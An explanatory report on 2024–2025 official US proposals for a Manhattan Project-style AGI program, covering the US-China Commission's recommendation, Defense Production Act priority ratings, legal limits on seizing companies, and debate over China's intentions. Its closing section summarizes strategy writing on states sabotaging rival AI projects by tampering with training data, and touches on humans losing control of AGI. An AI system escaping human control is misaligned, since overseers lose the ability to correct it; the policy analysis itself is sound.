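# Official calls for an American Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024 and 2025

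## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would mean

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. The Commission put this proposal at the top of the 32 recommendations in its annual report, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. During 2025, the Department of Energy and then President Trump also compared their own AI programs to the Manhattan Project. The best known of these is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to science.

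Officials can use "Manhattan Project" to mean an urgent effort with a large budget, which describes almost any well-funded program. They can also mean a repeat of what happened between 1942 and 1945, when the Army took charge of a field of research, kept it secret and retained the results. The Washington Times (2024) described the Commission's model as a secret crash project, which is closer to the second sense. Yet Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a Congress and a Trump administration that wanted to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating AI companies. An Army takeover of those companies would conflict sharply with that reluctance to regulate. To judge what the Commission was proposing, it helps to know how the original project worked and what powers Washington now has over private companies.

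### The wartime project

On 13 August 1942, the US Army Corps of Engineers took over the effort to build an atomic bomb and created the Manhattan Engineer District to run it. General Leslie Groves took command that September. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium; Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium; Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the weapons. These were the main sites, but some historians count more than 200 when they include universities and contractors, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025).

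The Army was in charge, but it relied on industry to build and run the big plants. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, Groves turned in particular to DuPont, an explosives and chemicals maker that was among the country's largest and most experienced industrial firms. The Nuclear Museum says he told the company that the President gave the bomb high priority and that success could affect the outcome of the war. DuPont agreed to operate Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plants and the plutonium, while DuPont remained a private company and left Hanford in 1946. This arrangement is usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated", and the Department of Energy still runs most of its national laboratories that way.

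DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual, but its type of contract was common. *General Personnel*, a volume of the Army's internal history of the project, lists cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for construction and industrial work, cost-plus-overhead contracts for research, and lump-sum or unit-price contracts as the remaining type. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses whatever the work costs and adds a set amount, so it carries nearly all the financial risk. This made sense for plants that nobody had built before and whose cost nobody could estimate.

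The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. The National Academies put the number at 500,000 to 600,000 because they count everyone who worked on the project at any time, and turnover was high. The project cost about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion at today's prices. Most of the money paid for plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only a small part paid for weapon design.

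Groves divided up the work so that most employees knew their own task but not its purpose. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing until he became President after Roosevelt's death in April 1945.

The project's purpose was also undisputed. The scientists pursued several ways of making the explosive material and two bomb designs, but all of this work was aimed at one product, an atomic bomb, and a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed that it worked.

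### AGI and the companies trying to build it

AGI is a vaguer target than an atomic bomb. MeriTalk reports the Commission's definition as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first half of that definition by equaling a competent person at every kind of mental work, even if the best mathematicians and engineers still beat it. The second half is closer to superintelligence, the usual word for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A government that wanted only the first might stop much sooner than one that wanted the second. There is no agreed test that would show either goal had been reached, as the test explosion in the desert did for the bomb.

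The other large difference is that an AI industry already existed. In late 2024, the companies training the most capable models included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and private money paid for nearly all of their work. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that October at a valuation of $157 billion. Three days after the Commission published its report, Amazon said it would double its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. Google and Meta could pay out of their own profits. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, much of it on data centers, while the federal government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research.

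Groves had money and authority, but he needed someone to create an industry for the Manhattan Project. By 2024 the AI industry already had its own capital and plans, and it was not obvious what the federal government would add. "Acquiring" AGI could mean paying a company to build it, buying it once a company had built it, or seizing it from the company.

### Four degrees of state involvement

Of these possibilities, sponsorship involves the least government control. The government pays for AI development or makes it easier, and the companies decide what to build. The Defense Department supported chip research in a similar way. From 1988 it paid Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, about $100 million a year, roughly half of the consortium's budget, and Sematech largely chose its own research program.

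Under state direction, companies keep their ownership and management but must meet priorities or conditions that the government sets. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when federal officials used the Defense Production Act to make suppliers fill vaccine-related contracts before other orders. The vaccine makers continued to manage their own companies.

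State control goes further because the government decides what companies build and release, whoever owns them. In early 1942 the War Production Board ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars. General Motors kept the same shareholders but spent the rest of the war making trucks, tanks and aircraft parts for the military. Writers on AI policy call it "soft nationalization" when a government gains this kind of control through contracts, regulation and security rules without changing who owns the companies.

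Nationalization, in the strict sense, means that the government takes ownership of a company or its assets. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors' shares in a bailout, and it sold the last of them in 2013. The Obama administration let the company's managers decide which cars to make. The government therefore had less say over General Motors as its majority owner than it had in 1942, when it owned no shares, so ownership and control are separate questions.

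The Manhattan Project does not fit exactly at any one of these points. The state owned the plants and the product and controlled the work, but it hired the companies rather than taking them over. A close copy for AGI might have federal data centers and federally owned models, with staff from OpenAI or Google running both for a fee. That would be a drastic change for the industry even if no company changed owners.

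### What Washington can legally do to a company

The simplest tool is a contract. A federal agency can offer money in return for security measures, access to a model or rights in the results, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline. The Commission had this tool in mind when it asked Congress for "broad multiyear contracting authority" covering AI, cloud and data center companies, a passage highlighted by a commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the proposal. A contract gives the agency more influence the more the company needs its business, and a company that can raise billions privately may not need it much.

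The Defense Production Act (DPA) can remove the option to decline. Congress passed it with seven titles in September 1950, during the Korean War. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The other three remain in operation and serve different purposes.

Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work where this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The highest priority is the DX rating, which the Commission wanted for its AGI effort. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship. Title I is well suited to getting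 chips or electrical equipment to a federal project ahead of other buyers. It is much less clear that a President could use it to make a company train a model it did not want to train.

Title III lets the government support domestic production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The sums have been modest by the standards of the AI industry. The Congressional Research Service calculates that Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, though the President can waive some of the requirements. Trump did so to expand petroleum production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).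 The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the DPA in its fiscal year 2027 budget, so the sums may grow.

Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. One allows the government to make voluntary agreements with private industry. These agreements can shield participants from antitrust claims, which could matter a great deal if officials asked rival AI companies to pool their work. Another allows the government to collect information, and it was the only DPA power that a President had already used on the frontier AI companies when the Commission wrote. The Biden administration's October 2023 order used it to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

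Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately been renewing it a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December extended it to 30 September. One sentence in a stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends it again to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

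During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add a rating to an existing contract, but contracts that already have a rating keep it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions never expire, including the section on voluntary agreements.

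A longer renewal is pending, and it would make Title I harder to use for AGI. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. It would also limit Title I to public health emergencies and to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the President. A President who wanted priority for an AI project would first have to declare an emergency. The bill had no Senate companion in August. The December 2025 extension was part of the annual defense authorization act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the next such act as uncertain in mid-November.

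Under the executive order that governs security classification, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. This generally excludes a company's own research, so companies tend to come under classification rules through a government contract, with clearances for staff and rules for buildings and computers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about their design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, inside government or out. No equivalent law exists for AI, and Congress would have to pass one before the government could impose Groves's kind of secrecy on a company that had no government work.

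The government can also take property outright, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation". In 1943 the Army used this power to clear farmers and townspeople from the land around Hanford. But a President cannot simply take a company on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against the President by 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Two statutes, including the DPA, permitted some seizures at the time, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions.

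Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President goes against Congress's will. He placed Truman's action in the last category because Congress had already chosen other ways of dealing with strikes.

The DPA's requisition power expired the year after that ruling. A President who wanted to seize OpenAI now would have to find another statute or ask Congress for a new one, and would then have to pay for the company. At its October 2024 valuation, OpenAI alone would have cost several times as much as the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Buying shares from a willing company would avoid the legal problem in the steel case but would still require funding.

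### Six questions for every proposal

Since the name "Manhattan Project" settles so little, it is more useful to ask the same six things of each proposal:

1. Is AGI the stated goal? A program that applies AI to fusion or drug research may lead to more capable models along the way, but that does not make it a race to AGI.
2. Who pays? Land, electricity and faster permits count as well as cash.
3. Who owns the result? For AI this mostly means the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can run.
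4. Who directs the work? The party that pays may leave every technical decision to someone else.
5. Is it one project or several? Groves ran competing methods under a single command, which is different from giving federal help to companies that compete with each other.
6. Does the text have legal force? A commission's recommendation binds nobody. An executive order binds federal agencies, reaches companies only where a law such as the DPA allows it, and cannot appropriate money. An act of Congress can do all of these things.

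## The 2024 recommendation to Congress

People in Washington were already comparing AI to the Manhattan Project before the Commission did. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read essay that the government would eventually run such a project for AGI. On 16 July the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, were drafting an executive order on AI. The order could lead to "Manhattan Projects" for military AI, according to Business Insider's *Trump's allies are working on a plan to create 'Manhattan Projects'* (2024), which summarized the Post's story the next day. The drafters also wanted the government to review regulations they considered burdensome, and they proposed industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models.

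The draft had no legal force because Trump held no office. Its aim was also narrower than AGI. The military could benefit greatly from AI that steers drones or finds ships in satellite images, and neither task requires AI that can match a human lawyer or chemist. Four months later, the Commission, an official body, made a proposal with a much broader aim.

### The Commission and its vote

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, described the Commission's origin in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Around 2000, Congress was debating whether to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization and grant it permanent normal trade relations. Lawmakers approved both, but they wanted someone to keep watch on China and the executive branch, so they created the Commission that October.

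The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the 12 commissioners, who serve two-year terms and are not members of Congress. In 2024 they included Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, and Randall Schriver, who had run Asia policy at the Pentagon during Trump's first term. Kuiken had been a national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

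The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publish their report. For the 2024 edition they heard 59 witnesses, traveled to Taiwan and Japan, and received classified and unclassified briefings, according to the opening letter of the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report is current as of 11 October 2024, and the Commission sent it to Congress on 19 November.

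All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. They also agreed that ten of the 32 recommendations were the most important, and they printed the AGI program first among them. News coverage called it the Commission's top recommendation, although the letter does not describe the ten as a ranking. In the following year's report, a new federal body for economic statecraft came first, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

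### The goal

The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" an AGI program, a more direct request than its calls to "consider legislation" on several other subjects, including biotechnology and Chinese imports. It gave the program two different goals, "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. A country can win a race by being ahead of its rival, even with modest technology, but to acquire AGI it must reach a fixed level of ability, whether or not anyone else is close.

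Further down, the Commission referred to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which is yet another goal. American companies could lead the world in AI for years without reaching AGI. The Commission said they were already in the lead, so this goal was arguably met before the program began.

The two-part definition of AGI adds to the difficulty, because an agency that signs a contract for AGI would have to decide which part the contractor must satisfy. If the system only has to match ordinary people, the contractor could finish with one that no leading scientist would find impressive. The contractor might never finish if the system has to beat the best minds at everything. (The Commission wrote that AGI would "surpass" the sharpest human minds, where MeriTalk's version has "usurp".)

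### The contracts

The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, and Congress appropriates most of it one year at a time. A multiyear contract is a partial exception, in which an agency agrees to buy something for several years, usually up to five, and pays a cancellation charge if Congress later declines to fund the rest. The Navy buys attack submarines this way because shipyards will not hire workers and order reactor parts based on a single year's budget.

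The same reasoning applies to data centers. Suppose an agency wants a company to build a data center that will take two years to finish and several more to pay for itself. A one-year contract would leave the company with most of the risk. If the agency committed to renting the computers for five years, the company could show that commitment to lenders, and might then build a larger facility or build it sooner. This would help a company that needs financing more than it would help Google or Microsoft.

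The Commission listed several industries in this clause, all in the plural, so it evidently expected the government to hire many companies. It did not ask for a federal laboratory like Los Alamos. The word "leading" favors companies that were already large, though "and others" would let an agency hire almost anyone. The Commission identified who would sign the contracts only as "the executive branch".

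### How a DX rating works

In the last clause, the Commission asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". These ratings are part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules that implements the priority powers of the Defense Production Act.

The system has two ratings, DO and the higher DX. The Defense Department routinely puts DO on most of its orders. A supplier that cannot deliver everything on time must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a program for DX, and they rarely do. Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved it in 2007 for the MRAP, a heavily armored truck that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

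The rating could affect an order for chips. In a hypothetical case, a company can deliver 20,000 AI processors a month and has promised all of its September output to a commercial cloud provider. On 1 July, a contractor building a federal data center orders 15,000 processors for delivery by 30 September.

1. The contractor marks the order DX, gives a specific delivery date, signs it and includes a standard statement that the order is for national defense. Without these elements it is an ordinary commercial order.
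2. The chip company has ten working days to accept or reject the order. It cannot refuse on the ground that it has already sold its September output.
3. The company checks whether it can meet the date without disturbing anyone else. If it had 15,000 spare processors in August, it could ship those, and the cloud provider would notice nothing.
4. In this case it has none to spare. It sends 15,000 of September's processors to the federal contractor and the remaining 5,000 to the cloud provider, which waits until October for the other 15,000.
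5. If the company needs more memory chips or circuit boards to fill the order, it passes the DX rating on to its own suppliers, who must then give its orders the same priority.

The federal contractor pays the normal price, because suppliers cannot charge extra for a rated order. The cloud provider generally cannot sue over the delay, because the Defense Production Act protects suppliers who break a contract in order to comply. A supplier who willfully ignores the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

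A DX rating does not increase a supplier's capacity. If the contractor had ordered 100,000 processors for the end of September, the chip company would have had to reject that date and offer the earliest one it could meet. When two DX orders conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first. The rating therefore helps each program less as more programs receive it. The Commission asked for DX ratings on "items" throughout the AI ecosystem, which could cover electrical transformers and cooling equipment as well as chips. Granting them would have put AI in direct competition with the missile and submarine programs that depend on the same rating.

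The location of chip factories also limits what a DX order can do. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, but the Commission reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. A DX order can put a federal buyer ahead of Nvidia's other customers, but it cannot compel a factory in Taiwan, outside the reach of American law, to make more chips.

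### What the Commission left out

The Commission gave no budget for the program and named no agency to lead it. The Defense Department's only role is to assign the ratings.

The Commission described the AGI program in less detail than three other proposals on the same list, though the program would probably have been far larger than any of them. To improve export controls, the Commission proposed a task force with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security adviser, and listed the departments that should send people to it. It also wanted the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licenses within 30 days. For quantum technology, it asked the White House science office to draw up a supply chain plan. The AGI recommendation may have been brief because lawmakers would have to draft any bill themselves, but that was also true of the more detailed proposals.

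The Commission also did not address ownership or control of the models. If the government pays a company to train a model, the contract has to specify who keeps the weights, whether the company can sell access to them, and whether the government can stop it from doing so. Congress could have followed the recommendation's wording with a program that left every model in private hands or one that put them all in government custody.

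The Commission also attached no safety conditions to the recommendation, such as tests before a system is used or a plan to keep control of a system that outperforms people at everything. In the chapter containing the recommendation, it discussed AI safety mainly as a subject of diplomacy, briefly describing China's attendance at a British summit in 2023 and its talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024.

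The Commission also did not say whether companies in the program would have to keep their models closed. This is the oddest omission, because in the same chapter the Commission warned that Chinese companies build on openly released American models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta was releasing its best models this way in 2024 and was an obvious candidate for a contract under the program. If Meta had built AGI with federal money and published the weights, China could have downloaded them the same day.

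### What the report shows about China

The evidence for the recommendation should be in chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which has a long section on AI. In that section, the commissioners compared the two countries on the main things AI development requires and found the United States ahead on most of them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and AMD dominate design; TSMC manufactures | About five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
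| Share of the world cloud market | 67 percent (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) | About 8 percent (Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) |
| AI models | In the lead, according to most experts | At least one year behind, according to industry insiders; at least two, according to Alibaba's chairman |
| Where the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in 2022 | 57 percent | 12 percent |
| Citations to AI research papers | 13.3 million | 8.8 million |

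Some of these leads were shrinking. In 2019 the United States had 65 percent of the top researchers and China had less than 3 percent. By June 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, some analysts thought that models from Baidu and Zhipu AI performed similarly to it on certain measures. Chinese companies were also renting American chips through foreign cloud services, which export controls did not fully cover. The Commission cited an estimate that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014.

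The Commission described a Chinese government that wanted AI for industry, surveillance and war. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The government was also moving data centers to western provinces, where power is cheap, and had invested about $6.2 billion of its own money in that project by June 2024. Of nearly 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded over eight months in 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, and 38 percent of those were for autonomous vehicles.

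None of these is an AGI program. The Commission did not discuss AGI anywhere in the AI section, and the chapter's opening recommendation uses the term without any later analysis to support it. The section also contains some evidence against a centralized Chinese push. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. Regulators were requiring companies to test their chatbots on tens of thousands of questions to ensure that the answers were politically safe. A government rushing to reach AGI would probably have given the chips to fewer companies and might have relaxed the tests.

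The Commission did offer one precedent for a Chinese crash program, Project 596, which produced the atomic bomb that China tested in 1964. China has therefore shown that it can run its own Manhattan Project, and it could presumably do so again. The Commission also thought poorly of much Chinese state planning, and quoted researchers who had found that most of the government's investment funds fell short of their goals because of bureaucracy, bad management and weak market discipline. It did not explain how an American program would avoid the same problems.

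The chapter draws on a hearing that the Commission held on 1 February 2024. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), covers three panels, which dealt with Chinese technology products in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. Neither co-chair mentioned AGI in his opening statement. But one of them, Jacob Helberg, argued that "parity means the West is losing" because China has about four times as many people as the United States. If each Chinese worker became as productive as an American one, he said, China could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military. His argument helps to explain why a country in the lead might still want a crash program.

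Helberg's multiplication is right, and it gives the United States a reason to want a lasting technological advantage, but it does not show that AGI is the way to get one. Better factory robots, cheaper energy and the ordinary AI tools that companies were already selling would also raise output per worker. To show that the United States should build AGI first, Helberg would have had to argue that AGI matters far more than everything else and that China might reach it first.

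### Helberg's claim and Lovely's reply

On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He added that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to the military and could expect to benefit from a large federal AI program. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, though it does not make him wrong.

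Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked for the evidence the same day. He reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the 793-page document mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He found nothing to support Helberg's statement, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely argued that if the Commission had solid evidence, it should have printed it, though he did not claim that China was definitely not racing.

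Lovely then examined the 2017 State Council plan, which American officials often cite as proof of China's ambitions. The plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for China's AI industry, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion in current dollars. He compared this with a 2024 commercial forecast that put China's AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and the American one at $224 billion. The target was only somewhat above the forecast for China, and meeting it would still leave China behind the United States. Lovely thought a government expecting AGI would have aimed much higher, since some forecasters believe AGI could more than double output per person in a single year.

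He also thought that the two-part definition of AGI left the program's goal unclear, and he listed technical mistakes. The commissioners wrote of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed; ChatGPT was launched with a model called GPT-3.5. They called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company, and they wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". All three mistakes are in chapter 3. (Lovely made a slip of his own when he gave the whole report 344 endnotes, since that chapter alone has more.)

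The mistakes are embarrassing for a body that advises Congress on technology, but they have little bearing on its recommendation. As one reader pointed out to Lovely, a person can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would change the balance of power. The same reader thought the 2017 plan was nearly useless as evidence, because most governments had changed their views on AI since then, and if Chinese leaders had decided to race for AGI, they had probably done so recently and in private. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, and worried that American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

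Lovely conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to China's intentions and said he planned to study the question further. But he took the Commission's silence as a sign that there might not be much evidence of a race for AGI, since the Commission has a professional staff, access to classified briefings and a mandate to study China.

The classified briefings complicate his argument a little. The Commission puts some findings in a classified annex, so it could have had evidence that it was unable to publish. Nothing in its letter to Congress suggests that it did. The letter lists briefing topics such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. A secret briefing on AGI remains possible because the list gives only examples, but the public has no reason to assume there was one.

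Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, also replied to Lovely, supporting his view of China. Gwern summarized a podcast in which Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, described meeting investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. Chinese leaders were more worried about chips, Taiwan and the falling birth rate, and nobody wanted to propose spending $1 billion on training a single model without clear support from the top. The people Hsu met expected that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it within a few years and sell it more cheaply.

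This account is secondhand, and one traveler's conversations cannot show what China's top leaders have decided. Gwern's summary also supports the Commission on one point. Hsu thought Chinese science was extremely good at following up other people's discoveries once the government had set a clear objective. If he is right, China could reach AGI soon after the United States without having raced for it. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, which the commissioners had not addressed.

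### China's intentions since the report

The Commission's estimate in chapter 3 that Chinese models were one or two years behind American ones went out of date almost immediately. On 20 November 2024, the day after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 model, which works through problems step by step before answering. The full version followed in January 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's comparable model on several tests.

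DeepSeek's success showed that China was closer than the Commission had thought. It did not show whether the Chinese state wanted AGI, but some Chinese companies did. DeepSeek describes AGI as its mission, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI. Alibaba said it would spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, most of it commercial investment similar to what its American competitors were making.

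Official statements are harder to interpret, partly because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a category that includes ordinary chatbots. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to the technology's development and its risks. An American reader could take this as a commitment to AGI or as a comment on ChatGPT, released five months earlier.

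Later policies were mostly about using AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping invoked the "whole-nation system", the approach China associates with its nuclear and satellite programs. This sounds much like a Manhattan Project, but in the same speech he called for an emphasis on applications. In August 2025 the State Council published detailed guidelines for the AI+ initiative. Its main targets were for adoption, with AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for carrying out AI+ across the economy.

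China has also created a national AI investment fund, with about $8 billion in January 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spent more than 25 times that amount on capital projects in 2024.

Specialists who followed these policies tended to agree with Lovely. An article in The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, said that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI", but that commissions and think tanks in Washington were calling for an AGI Manhattan Project anyway. The Commission itself has since published *Two Loops*, a paper on the industrial side of China's AI strategy, which describes how openly released Chinese models strengthen the country's position in manufacturing.

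Helberg's claim is therefore about half right. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state helps them with money, electricity and favorable policy. But the government has not announced a central AGI project, and its published targets are for putting AI to use. A secret program is possible, though one at the frontier would need enormous numbers of scarce chips that would be hard to divert without the companies and their suppliers noticing. The United States was in a similar position in late 2024, with private companies pursuing AGI and no government project, which is why the Commission was asking for one.

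China did not respond to the recommendation with a matching project. Its foreign ministry routinely dismisses the Commission's reports as biased. The more considered response came in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang, without naming the United States, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organization for cooperation on it. The proposal required little of China and appealed to countries that could not hope to build frontier models themselves, so it is weak evidence about what China was doing at home.

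### How Kuiken and Schriver explained the idea

Two of the commissioners spoke to Axios on 4 February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Kuiken said he had proposed the AGI idea to his colleagues, and his case for it differed from Helberg's. He had told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

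This argument does not require evidence that China is racing to build AGI. If AGI would be decisive and the United States knows little about Chinese research, preparing for the worst could be sensible. Kuiken could also point to DeepSeek as the kind of surprise he had in mind. The weakness is that the same reasoning would justify a crash program for any technology that might be decisive and that China might be developing without American knowledge. To choose AGI and decide how much to spend on it, Congress would still need an estimate of how likely the danger was, which Kuiken did not give in the interview.

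Asked what the program would involve, Kuiken said that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The government owned what DuPont made at Hanford, but Kuiken did not say whether the government would own an AGI that it had paid a company to build.

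When Axios raised the fear that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government have this capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks and said that "we're gonna have to confront those issues" along the way. His answer assumes that some government will control the system, which is what people who worry about losing control doubt. It also suggests that he pictured the government holding AGI, which goes further than the contracts he had just described.

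Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, answered the question about regulation. He thought the Trump administration wanted to free companies to innovate but was not "completely allergic to regulations" in a field like this one. He was more worried that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead. He also thought the news about DeepSeek had come at a helpful time, because the administration was considering tighter export controls. Those controls would slow China whether or not Congress funded an American AGI program, and the Commission had made separate recommendations to strengthen them.

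## Arguments against a race to AGI, and the replies

The Commission recommended a race to AGI without arguing for it at length. Other writers have since debated the idea in much more detail, and three opponents of a race wrote one of the clearest explanations of why a country might want to join one.

### The case for racing

The main reason to race is that whoever builds AGI first might never lose the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.) The AI's owner makes 10,000 copies and has them design the next generation. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the owner would get a decade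 of AI development in one year. A rival that reached the same starting point a year later would be ten years behind at the old pace. Aschenbrenner concluded in his June 2024 essay that superintelligence would let its owner dominate any military without it.

A lead in AI is worth little if rivals can steal a model's weights, because they then have the model without paying to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in an iPhone, or in the office messaging app Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government project could vet its staff, isolate its computers and ask the intelligence agencies for help.

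The argument about money is weaker, since private companies were already paying for very large data centers. But the government could pay for things investors neglect, such as research into controlling AI systems. It could also pool competing companies' chips to train a larger model than any of them could train alone.

All of this matters more if a rival is close behind. The Commission had little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. Kuiken would answer that the United States should not wait for proof.

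### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States win such a race. If the American project succeeded, China would be at the mercy of a far stronger rival, and if the Americans lost control of their system, China would suffer along with everyone else. Either prospect would give Chinese leaders a reason to stop the project before it finished.

China would have several ways to sabotage an American project. It could begin by spying on the project. Hackers or bribed insiders could then tamper with the training data so that the finished model performed badly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, China could openly attack a data center's cooling system or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

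Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. In that Cold War standoff, neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, each country expects its rivals to disable any AI project that threatens them, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

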